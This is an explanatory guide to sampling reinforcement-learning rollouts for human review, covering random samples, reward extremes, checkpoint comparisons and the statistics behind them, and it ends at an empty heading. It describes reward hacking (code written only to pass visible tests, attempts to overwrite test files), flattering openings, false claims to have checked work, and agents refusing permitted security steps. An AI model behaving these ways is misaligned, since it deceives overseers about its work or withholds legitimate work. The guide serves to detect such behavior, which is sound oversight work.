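# Choosing which model outputs to read: random samples, extremes and comparisons between checkpoints

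## What a training run leaves to read, and five ways to choose from it

Reinforcement learning is a stage in the training of many language models. The model attempts a task several times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make models better at mathematics and programming, and to make their answers more helpful or less harmful.

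*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a reasoning model, reports a run that produced 512 outputs at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. Each output could be up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and late in the run it could be twice that.

Nobody can read every attempt a model makes during a training run. Charts summarize the attempts, and automated monitors can search them for things somebody has thought to describe, but a person who wants to see what the model is doing has to choose a few to read. They can read a uniform random sample, the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards, attempts from around a sudden jump in reward, attempts of unusual length or format, or the answers of two versions of the model side by side. Each method tends to reveal some behaviors and hide others.

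### From prompt to checkpoint

A *rollout* is one complete attempt by a model at one prompt or task. NVIDIA's *Rollout Collection*, a tutorial for its training software, lists the parts of a rollout as the input, the model's reasoning and tool calls (such as requests to run a command), the final output and a score. The readable record of a rollout is its *transcript*. Other writers use "completion", "trajectory" or "trace" to mean nearly the same thing. The *reward* is the number that the training program assigns to each rollout and updates the model to increase.

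DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a convenient example because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 32 questions from mathematics, programming and logic. The model answered each question 16 times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers differed. Fixed rules then scored the answers. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. A second part of the reward, with equal weight, depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags.

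These rewards count only by comparison. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), treats the *G* rollouts for one question as a group and computes an "advantage" for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout *i*, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. The update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, within limits on how far the model can move at once. If all the answers earn the same reward, none scores above or below the mean. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question on which all eight rollouts fail, so the group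 adds nothing to the update.

The next step starts from new questions and a slightly different model. The training program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, which people can load later and question as often as they like. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, in runs of 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source version of the algorithm, lists a default of every 500 steps.

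A reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the program computes it instead of doing the task. For example, code can pass every test by recognizing the test inputs and printing the expected outputs, without solving the problem. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models (models that learn to judge answers) on its reasoning questions because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs. It did use them for general questions in the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, but it added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. A hacked rollout and a legitimate one may have identical rewards, so someone or something has to examine the transcript to tell them apart.

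### What stays in the log

The *pool* is the set of rollouts a reader can choose from, and it can be much smaller than the set the run produced. By default, Hugging Face's trainer records statistics but no text: the mean reward and its spread, the mean, minimum and maximum output length, the share of outputs that hit the length limit, and the share in groups with identical rewards. If a user turns on text logging, the trainer logs a sample of prompts and outputs, by default every ten steps. The *Config Explanation* for verl, another open-source training library, gives an example configuration that tests the model on validation questions every two steps but logs none of its answers.

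Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* describes a fuller record. Each rollout has one line listing its reward, group, lengths and sampling step. A separate file holds the text and grading details, but by default it covers only four groups per training iteration. With 32 questions per step, as at DeepSeek, seven in eight rollouts would have no saved text. A reader could still sort those rollouts by reward or length but couldn't read them. Anyone who wants to read a run's outputs afterwards therefore has to decide before it starts how many groups to save text for.

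Cleaning shrinks the pool further. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis. This was reasonable because they aimed to validate an evaluation, but a reader looking for crashes would want those runs back. A random sample taken after cleaning represents only the runs that were kept.

### Five sampling rules

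A *sampling rule* is a stated method for picking rollouts from the pool. "I looked through some transcripts" is not a sampling rule because it doesn't say how the transcripts were picked. A usable rule lets a second person with the same log draw the same sample or an equivalent one. Dubois and colleagues list many variants, as do Husain and Shankar (2025) in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, and a good number of them are related to the five rules here.

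To take a *uniform random sample*, the reader numbers every rollout in the pool, uses a random number generator to pick as many different rollouts as there is time to read, and reads exactly those. Every rollout then has the same chance of selection. Taking the first few rollouts in each log file, or swapping a dull transcript for a livelier one, would make those chances unequal.

Reading *the highest and lowest rewards over the whole pool* means sorting all rollouts by reward and taking equal numbers from the top and the bottom. If reward is either 1 or 0, thousands of rollouts may tie for first place, and drawing among them at random is the neutral way to choose. The selection also depends on which reward is used for sorting. DeepSeek added a score for correctness to a score for format. If each score is 1 or 0, the lowest-ranked answers are both wrong and badly formatted, and a sample taken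 from the bottom will include wrong answers in good format only after those run out.

Extremes can also be chosen within each prompt's group of rollouts. The reader draws prompts at random, discards those whose rollouts all earned the same reward, and reads the best and worst rollout for each remaining prompt. Both rollouts answer the same question, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap between them, and the GRPO update acts on this contrast. When extremes are chosen from the whole pool, the best rollouts may mostly be answers to easy questions and the worst mostly answers to impossible ones.

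To choose *around a jump in reward*, the reader starts with the chart of mean reward per step and picks a window, say ten steps. For each step, the reader subtracts the mean reward of the ten steps before it from the mean of the ten steps after it. The step with the largest difference is the jump. The reader then draws random samples of equal size from the ten steps before the jump and the ten steps after it, and compares them. R1-Zero's training shows two ways this can go wrong. First, a change of settings can cause the jump. R1-Zero's performance and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, which DeepSeek attributes to raising the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at that step. The reader should therefore check the history of settings before looking for a new behavior. Second, the window can be too short. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time, enough for 16 updates, so outputs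 from neighboring steps often came from the same version of the model, and a window of two or three steps could contain no change.

A program can find *outliers in length or format* without understanding what the rollouts say. It computes a simple measure for every rollout, such as its length, the number of tool calls, or the share of words in the expected language, or it checks for required tags. The reader then looks at the rollouts at both ends of the scale, or the ones that fail the check. DeepSeek included the language measure in the reward for R1 after R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer during training, so the longest answers in the whole pool would come largely from the end of the run. Ranking each rollout against others from the same step removes that trend, and ranking it against others for the same prompt allows for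 questions that need long answers.

The rule of *two checkpoints side by side* usually calls for new rollouts. Both checkpoints answer the same list of prompts under identical settings, and the reader compares the answers in pairs, in shuffled order, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which. If there are too many pairs to read, the reader draws some at random. Some differences will appear even if training changed nothing, because a model seldom answers the same prompt twice in the same words. NVIDIA's tutorial warns that even a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness in word choice, does not guarantee the same result. The rule should also state how many training steps separate the checkpoints, because a pair 20 steps apart can date a change far more closely than a pair 500 steps apart.

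### Two purposes of reading

People read rollouts either to find behaviors that nobody had listed or to estimate a known behavior's *base rate*, the share of rollouts in the whole pool that show it. A sample that works well for finding new behaviors may be useless for estimating a base rate.

Discovering a behavior takes only one clear instance, even if the reader found it through biased selection. A rule that favors strange rollouts helps if the behavior happens to be among them. Estimating how often the behavior occurs requires a definition that stays fixed during the count and a known chance of selection for every rollout in the pool. If a reader opens the fifty highest-reward rollouts and finds twenty hacked solutions, the reader knows that the model hacks its reward, but not how often it does so over the whole run.

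The running example in the guide by Dubois and colleagues went through both stages. A model had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security exercises. The researchers read some low-scoring transcripts and found several in which the agent declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or gave up halfway. That was a plausible reason for the low scores, but a handful of transcripts chosen for their low scores could not show how common refusals were. The researchers write that exploration alone is not sufficient to establish rigorous evidence. A keyword search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in varied language. So the researchers defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, had a language model sort whole transcripts into them, and checked its classifications against human labels.

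A small random sample gives a fair but rough estimate of a common behavior, but Husain and Shankar note that it can miss rare cases. For rare failures, they recommend targeted samples, chosen using signals that accompany the failure. They still include some random rollouts in every batch to catch failures that the current signals don't describe.

### An invented run to compare the rules

Real runs seldom come with a list of everything the model did, so it is hard to say what a given sample missed. This section therefore uses an invented run, and all its figures are made up. A developer trains a model to write code, with a reward that depends on tests the model can see. The run has 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, and the log keeps the full text of all 204,800 rollouts. One reader has time to read 100 of them. The rollouts include four behaviors that the developer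 would want to know about, but the reader doesn't know at the start what they are.

| Behavior | How common | Link to reward | Link to length or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Code written to pass only the visible tests | 0.5% of rollouts | Always full reward | None specified |
| (b) Repetition up to the length limit | 0.2% of rollouts | Always zero reward | Always at the length limit |
| (c) A flattering opening | Rises steadily from 2% at step 100 to 12% at step 200 | None | Grows with time |
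| (d) A false claim to have checked the work | 1% of rollouts | None | None |

Only (a) is reward hacking. Behavior (b) is a malfunction of the kind that Dubois and colleagues include among their signals of incoherence, such as repetitive outputs and agents stuck in loops.

Behavior (c), flattery, has a well-known real counterpart. Lambert's course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes the update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, released on April 25, 2025. The new version validated nearly anything a user wrote, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later. Its training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. In the invented run, too, the reward curve would look the same without the flattery.

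Behavior (d) is not linked to any number in the log. Even a reader who opens one of these rollouts may miss it, because the claim looks like any other closing remark and only the tool calls show that the model never ran the check.

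## How much a random sample can show

In a uniform random sample, every rollout has the same chance of selection, regardless of reward, length or time. The chance of finding a behavior therefore depends only on how common it is, how many rollouts the reader opens and how good the reader is at noticing it. The reader can calculate that chance before opening any rollouts.

### The chance of finding a behavior

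Suppose that a share *p* of the rollouts in the pool shows some behavior. A reader who opens one of them notices the behavior with probability *s*, the *reader sensitivity*. One random draw leads to a finding with probability *ps* and to nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. After *n* draws the chance of having found nothing is (1 − *ps*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one finding is

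$$P = 1 - (1 - ps)^n$$

The table below shows the results of this formula for the invented run. The description of that run doesn't include the rate of flattery before step 100. The table uses an assumed rate of zero for those steps, which gives the lowest possible base rate, 3.5% of the pool.

| Behavior | Base rate | Chance of a finding in 100 reads, s = 1 | The same, s = 0.5 | Reads needed for a 95% chance, s = 1 |
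|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Code written to pass only the visible tests | 0.5% | 39% | 22% | 598 |
| (b) Repetition up to the length limit | 0.2% | 18% | 10% | 1,497 |
| (c) A flattering opening | 3.5% | 97% | 83% | 85 |
| (d) A false claim to have checked the work | 1% | 63% | 39% | 299 |

A reader who reads 100 rollouts will almost certainly see the flattery but probably miss the reward hacking. The repetition is the easiest of the four to recognize, but the reader has less than a one-in-five chance of opening an example. The last column comes from setting *P* to 0.95 and solving for *n*, which gives roughly 3/(*ps*), so halving the base rate doubles the number of rollouts to read.

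The base rate and the reader's sensitivity enter the formula only as a product. A false claim that occurs in 1% of rollouts and is noticed half the time is as hard to find as a hack that occurs in 0.5% and is always noticed. But the reader can increase *s*. Someone who reads only the final answers, not the tool calls, has zero sensitivity to behavior (d) and won't find it at any sample size.

Two readers are more likely to find a false claim if they read separate samples. If each notices half of the false claims, independently of the other, they have a 53% chance of finding at least one when both read the same 100 rollouts, and a 63% chance when each reads a different 100. They still need some overlap to learn how much each of them misses.

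The formula also allows the same rollout to be drawn more than once. With 204,800 rollouts this makes no practical difference, but in a small pool it does. If 3 of 100 transcripts show a behavior and the reader opens 50 different ones, the chance of seeing at least one of the three is 88%, while the formula gives 78%. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals*, a paper on testing animal shipments for disease, gives the exact calculation for small populations and imperfect tests.

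### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the reader opens 100 random rollouts and finds no reward hacking. The behavior may still exist, but it can't be very common, or the sample would probably have contained some. To put a number on "very common", take a reader who never misses anything and look for the base rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

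Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After zero findings in *n* independent reads, the upper 95% confidence bound on the base rate is about 3/*n*. For 100 reads, the bound is 3% (2.95% without the approximation). In the invented run, finding no hacked rollouts in 100 reads is compatible with a total of anywhere from zero to about 6,000.

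Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to a 1981 paper by Louis and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), the medical paper on interpreting "zero numerators", or counts of zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand use the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. Even if the two agents were equally risky, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule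 to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, and limited it to samples of more than 30.

The bound is higher if the reader misses some cases. If the reader catches a fraction *s* of them (the reader's sensitivity), finding none in *n* outputs limits only the product *ps*, so the bound on *p* is about 3/(*ns*). Finding none in 100 outputs puts the base rate below about 3.7% at a sensitivity of 80%, and below about 5.9% at 50%. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, use this arithmetic to plan for about 75 human-read transcripts to rule out a 5% rate at 80% sensitivity. Readers seldom know their own sensitivity. One way to estimate it is to mix known examples into the sample and count how many the reader flags.

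The rule also helps readers decide when to stop. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise developers to read at least 100 traces and to continue until more traces stop revealing new kinds of failure. If the traces come from a random sample and 30 in a row show nothing new, failures of unseen kinds could still make up nearly 10% of the pool. Even that figure is a little optimistic, because a reader who keeps going until such a run appears will sometimes get one by luck.

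Winkler and colleagues object to treating the upper bound as an estimate. They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. A doctor who wanted to be cautious about the test might use the rule-of-three bound, 3 in 13,000, as its false-positive rate, which would give the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The paper's own estimate of the false-positive rate, which drew on medical experts, gives a 5.3% chance. Being cautious about the test therefore understated the risk to the child. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't use the 3% upper bound from a clean sample as the rate of hacking in a later calculation.

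Some researchers prefer to combine the sample with what people already knew. If doctors expected the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, then seeing 167 patients without a reaction lowers that limit to 0.11%, far below the 1.8% given by the rule of three. Someone who has counted hacks in earlier training runs could make a similar calculation. But the low figure comes mostly from assuming that the new case resembles the old, which is risky when training is changing the model. The rule of three is crude, but it doesn't require that assumption.

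### Rollouts that resemble one another

All of this arithmetic assumes independent draws from the whole pool. Readers often break that assumption by opening several rollouts of the same prompt, because logs such as Thinking Machines' store them together.

Rollouts of one prompt share its difficulty, its wording and any flaw in its tests. Suppose that in the invented run the model writes code for the visible tests only on prompts where those tests are weak, and that all 16 rollouts of such a prompt do it. The hacked 0.5% of the pool would then be 64 of the run's 12,800 groups. A reader who draws 100 prompts and opens one rollout from each still has a 39% chance of finding the hack. If the reader draws 10 prompts and opens ten rollouts from each, the chance falls to 5%, because either all ten rollouts from a prompt contain the hack or none do.

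Real cases usually lie between full independence and this extreme. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, written for people who test animals in herds, gives the standard correction, the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (b - 1)\rho$$

Here *b* is the number of rollouts (or cows) sampled from each group. The intracluster correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if rollouts of the same prompt are no more alike than rollouts of different prompts, and 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the number of reads by *D* gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent reads that would carry as much information. With ten rollouts from each of ten prompts and a ρ of 0.5, *D* is 5.5, so the 100 reads carry as much information as about 18 independent ones. The rule-of-three bound after a clean sample then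 rises from 3% to roughly 15%.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* by running models on the same questions many times, usually 64. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, ρ ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71. Ten rollouts from each of ten prompts would be worth about 27 independent reads at the low end of the GAIA range and about 13 at the high end.

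These figures are for answer correctness and may not be a good guide to other behaviors. A flattering opening could appear on almost any prompt and have a ρ near zero. A hack that depends on one kind of broken test could have a ρ well above any in the GAIA results.

The remedy is to draw prompts first and then one rollout from each. With *b* = 1 the design effect is 1, whatever the correlation. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same advice by splitting the variance of an average score into two parts. For *m* prompts with *b* rollouts each,

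$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mb}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance among rollouts of the same prompt. If the reader's time fixes the total *mb*, nothing can change the second term, and the first shrinks as the number of prompts grows. In their example the variance between prompts is five times the variance within them, and the budget is 400 runs. Using 100 prompts with 4 runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using 10 prompts with 40 runs each.

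Drawing prompts first gives every rollout an equal chance of selection as long as all groups are the same size. If crashes or cleaning have removed some rollouts, those left in smaller groups are more likely to be selected, and the reader has to correct any count for this. Drawing prompts first makes little difference in a large pool, since 100 uniform draws from the invented run would contain on average only 0.4 pairs from the same prompt. It matters more in an evaluation with few tasks, such as Cybench, which has 40 exercises. A reader with time for 100 transcripts should take two or three from each.

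Rollouts from the same training step are also related, because they come from the same version of the model or from versions a few updates apart. Reading one rollout for each of the 64 prompts in step 150 shows a lot about how the model behaves at that step but little about the rest of the run.

### What random reading finds and what it costs

A random sample is good at showing what the model normally does, such as how it lays out an answer, how much it explains and how it finishes. If a habit occurs in 3% or more of rollouts, a reader who can recognize it has at least a 95% chance of seeing it in a random sample of 100. This is true even if the habit doesn't affect the reward or anything else in the log. In the invented run, the reader can expect to see three or four flattering openings.

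The same reader would have trouble telling that the flattery was growing. Of 100 random rollouts, about 25 come from steps 101 to 150 and another 25 from steps 151 to 200. On average, the first group would contain one flattering opening and the second two or three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Short episodes are even harder to catch. If half of the rollouts in two consecutive steps showed some strange behavior that then stopped, the episode would make up 0.5% of the pool. Someone reading 100 random rollouts would have a 39% chance of seeing it, most likely as a single odd rollout with nothing to mark it as part of an episode. Behaviors that occur on only a few prompts are also easy to miss because they make up so little of the pool. If a model always gave a dangerous answer to 5 of the 12,800 prompts, those answers would make up 0.04% of rollouts, and the reader would have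 about a 4% chance of seeing one.

Most outputs in a random sample are ordinary. In the invented run, about 95 of the 100 rollouts would show none of the four behaviors. That is a good reason not to use random reading for rare behaviors that can be found more directly. For example, every case of repetition is at the length limit, so a reader can look there instead of reading 1,500 random rollouts. Such a shortcut exists only if the behavior leaves a mark in the log and somebody has thought to check for it, and the false claims in behavior (d) leave no mark.

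A sample supports a claim about how often a behavior occurs only if each output had a known chance of being selected. This also applies when the reader finds no examples of the behavior. If a reader picks 100 transcripts because they look interesting and finds no problems, that result puts no upper bound on how often problems occur. A random sample can also help answer questions that nobody had asked when it was drawn, because the selection didn't favor any behavior. For example, 100 rollouts drawn at random to study one behavior can later be used to estimate how often the model apologizes.

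To estimate how common a behavior is from a random sample, a reader has to know each output's chance of being selected, but the chances don't have to be equal. A reader can open suspicious rollouts at ten times the normal rate and correct for it by giving each of them a tenth of the weight in the count. Estimating frequencies is therefore a reason to select outputs at random, but it doesn't require spending most of the reading time on ordinary ones.

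A count can be unreliable even when the sample is random. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens*, a European report on disease surveillance, notes that one positive test doesn't show that a disease is more common than the threshold the survey was designed to detect. Likewise, one hacked solution in 100 random rollouts is compatible with base rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

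A reader who discovers a behavior and measures its rate in the same sample will also tend to overestimate that rate. In the invented run, 0.5% of rollouts contain hacking, but a reader who finds it in a sample of 100 has seen at least one case, and so will estimate at least 1%. The average estimate across all samples that contain the hack is about 1.3%, more than twice the true rate. The reader can avoid this bias by settling on a definition after the discovery and then counting cases in a fresh sample. That sample would need about 3,000 rollouts to measure a rate of 0.5% to within a quarter of a percentage point.

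## How choosing by reward, length or format changes what is found

A reader who opens 100 random rollouts from the invented run has a 39% chance of seeing code written only for the visible tests. Picking rollouts by reward can raise that chance to near certainty, but it lowers the chance of seeing repetition to zero. Both effects come from one ratio, which the reader can often roughly estimate before opening any rollouts.

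### Enrichment

*Enrichment* is a behavior's share among the selected rollouts divided by its base rate. Let *B* mean that a rollout shows the behavior, and *S* that it lies in the part of the pool from which the reader draws, such as the top 1% by reward. Bayes' rule gives the behavior's share within that part:

$$P(B \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(S)}$$

Dividing both sides by the base rate, $P(B)$, gives the enrichment:

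$$E = \frac{P(B \mid S)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(S \mid B)}{P(S)}$$

*E* is the share of the behavior's cases that lie in the selected part, divided by the share of all rollouts that lie there. If the top 1% of rewards holds 1% of the cases, *E* is 1 and the reader does no better than with a random sample. If it holds all of them, *E* is 100, the maximum for this rule. If it holds none, reading more of the top 1% won't find any.

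If the reward is pass or fail and 40% of rollouts pass, all 1,024 rollouts that show behavior (a), code written for the visible tests, are among the 81,920 passes. Reading only passes therefore raises their share from 0.5% to 1.25%, an enrichment of 2.5, and raises the chance of finding a case in 100 reads from 39% to 72%. Selecting by reward can't raise it further because the hacks get the same reward as every honest success. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found that this method fails when scores are capped.

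Now suppose the reward is continuous and includes points for speed. Code that only prints the expected outputs runs very fast, so every case of (a) lands in the top 1% of rewards. Half of the 2,048 rollouts in that top 1% are hacks, so a reader who opens ten of them at random has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one hack.

Behavior (d), the false claim to have checked the work, appears in 1% of rollouts whether the reader chooses passes, failures or the top 1% by reward. Behavior (b), the endless repetition, never appears among the high-reward rollouts. But it appears in half of the longest 0.4% of rollouts, 250 times the rate among all rollouts.

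Flattery, behavior (c), shows how a selection rule can over-represent a behavior that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the pass rate climbs steadily from 20% to 60% over the run, still averaging 40%. Passes then come mostly from later steps, when flattery is more common. Flattery appears in about 4.6% of passes and 2.8% of failures, against 3.5% of the whole pool. A reader who compared passes with failures might conclude that the grader rewards flattery, although within any single step flattery makes no difference to the reward. Comparing rollouts from the same step avoids this mistake.

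### Why high rewards gather scoring errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its connection to a goal once people use it to guide decisions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Two of them require no change to the system being measured and arise whenever someone selects cases for their high scores, as a reader does when sorting a log by score.

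In the simpler of these two cases, the reward *M* is the true quality *G* plus random error. A rollout with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but it probably also has a large error in its favor. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the error averages zero, and μ is the average quality, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G - \mu \mid M] = h^2 (M - \mu), \qquad h^2 = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

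where $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the error. When the two variances are equal, *h*² is 0.5, and half of a top rollout's lead over the average is error.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this effect for the best-scoring of *K* candidates, whose score overstates its quality on average by $(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$. Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws, which is about 1.77 for a group of 16 rollouts. If *h*² is 0.5, the best-scoring of the 16 scores about 1.77 standard deviations above average but is only about 0.88 better. It is still a good choice for someone who wants a good answer, and it is a better place than a random rollout to look for the grader's mistakes.

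The other case is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. In the invented run with points for speed, faster code is generally better, except in the fastest 1%, where half the programs solve nothing.

The quality of the highest-scoring answers depends on how often the grader makes huge errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study a reward equal to true quality plus independent error, where quality has an upper limit. An extreme score needs either high quality or a huge error, and the less rare of the two is the more likely cause. With normally distributed errors, huge ones are so rare that the highest-scoring answers approach the best possible quality. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, quality at the top levels off below the best possible.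 With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of Student's *t* distribution, quality at the top falls back to the average, because an extreme score then mostly reflects an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, higher scores at the top go with lower quality.

Gui and colleagues also tested 13 real reward models on five sets of tasks with answers that a program could verify. They checked whether the top-scoring eighth of each prompt's answers was correct more often than the average answer. It was correct less often in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, all in Python programming. For most of these reward models, a reader who opened the top eighth would find mainly good answers. But the models that wrote the answers had not trained against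 these reward models. Training against a reward model reinforces whatever scored well in earlier steps, including errors, so the top eighth may then contain more of them.

Sorting by reward therefore works best for a reader who suspects hacking and wants a clear example. It also gives a minimum for the base rate if the reader samples at random within the top group. If half of the top 1% are hacks, at least 0.5% of the pool must be. But the sample gives no maximum, because outputs with lower rewards can also be hacks, and it misrepresents the model's ordinary work. Sorting also can't find an exploit that isn't in the log. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection returns only outputs the model has already produced, so finding a rare exploit depends on its probability and the number of attempts.

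Some high-reward errors are hard to spot even when someone reads the output. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, defines a *false positive* as a reward for an incorrect response. If the developer wants valid reasoning as well as a correct answer, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive, and the reader has to follow the steps to catch it.

### What low rewards gather

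Most low-reward rollouts are ordinary failures, but some are failed hacks, refusals or environment faults. A model that tries to overwrite the test file but lacks write permission earns nothing, and its transcript shows the attempt more plainly than many successful hacks do. Refusals also earn nothing, as Dubois and colleagues found on Cybench. A missing tool or a crashed server can produce a zero whatever the model did. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking for these cases in error messages and in transcripts that ended close to a message or step limit, which can point to faulty tools or a badly designed task.

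Some low-reward answers are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four programs that check mathematical answers, using 4,990 correct answers rewritten without changing their meaning, such as by adding a period at the end. Depending on the program, between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers it claimed to handle were accepted. For one widely used program in its default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another never rejected a correct answer that it managed to judge, but it gave no verdict on almost 13% of the correct answers, usually because it could not parse them. A training log that records both rejections and missing verdicts as zero would hide this difference.

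These percentages describe artificial rewrites, which a model in training wouldn't produce in the same proportions. *TinyV* (2025) studied the same problem in reinforcement learning and traced most wrongful rejections to ordinary words in either the model's answer or the reference answer. A reader can spot such cases quickly by comparing the two answers side by side.

Graders' errors are easiest to find where the reward is surprising. Suppose that a checker rejects 5% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If the model answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time, almost half of the recorded failures are correct answers, compared with about 0.3% if it answers correctly 5% of the time. Similar arithmetic applies to hacks. If the model honestly solves a prompt once in 100 attempts, and the tests also accept 1% of its wrong solutions, about half of the passes are false. A reader looking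 for a faulty grader should therefore read failures on easy prompts and successes on hard ones. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend sampling cases where the model should have succeeded, and cases where it solved harder tasks while failing easier ones.

### Extremes over the whole pool and within one prompt

To find surprising rewards, the reader needs to know how hard each prompt is, and sorting the whole pool by reward ignores difficulty. In *GHPO* (2025), a study of training on mathematics, about 60% of the problems were still too hard for the model even later in the run. The lowest rewards in such a pool come largely from problems the model never solves, so reading those outputs reveals more about the choice of problems than about changes in the model.

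With a continuous reward, the pile-up depends on how much of the variation lies between prompts. Suppose that 80% of the variance in reward is between prompts and 20% is between rollouts of the same prompt, both roughly normal. By the same formula as before, on average 80% of a top rollout's lead over the pool comes from its prompt. Learned reward models can add to the distortion. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that a common way of training them uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores therefore doesn't affect the training loss. It also leaves the order within the prompt unchanged, but it can move the whole group to the top or bottom of the pool.

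Subtracting each prompt's average score before sorting can remove real information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They estimated each prompt's average from separately generated answers, subtracted it, and kept the top 30%. This replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers, depending on the reward model. The dropped answers had average ratings of 3.15 to 3.31, while their replacements averaged 2.65 to 2.92. A reader who wants to know where the model does well or badly should therefore keep the differences between prompts. Someone who wants to know what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one at the same task should compare within prompts.

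Within-prompt comparison has a blind spot of its own. With pass/fail rewards and *G* independent rollouts per prompt, *VeriGate* (2026) gives the probability that all of them earn the same reward:

$$p^G + (1 - p)^G$$

where *p* is the chance that one rollout passes. For a group of 16, this is close to zero when *p* is 0.5, but it is 44% when *p* is 0.05 and 85% when *p* is 0.01. These groups have no best or worst rollout, so the rule discards them, along with any behavior that all their rollouts share. If a broken environment makes every attempt at a prompt fail, the reader never sees it. The same is true if weak tests let every attempt pass by hacking, as in the earlier example where all 16 rollouts of 64 prompts did so. Within-prompt comparison would discard every hack in that run.

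Reading the highest-reward rollout works much better when one rollout in a group hacks and the other 15 are honest. The hack ties for the highest reward with any honest attempts that pass, and the reader picks among them at random. If each honest attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the reader will pick the hack 93% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, this falls to 12.5%. A reader with limited time should therefore start with groups in which only one or two rollouts passed, then add a few groups in which all rollouts earned the same reward.

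### Reading on both sides of a jump

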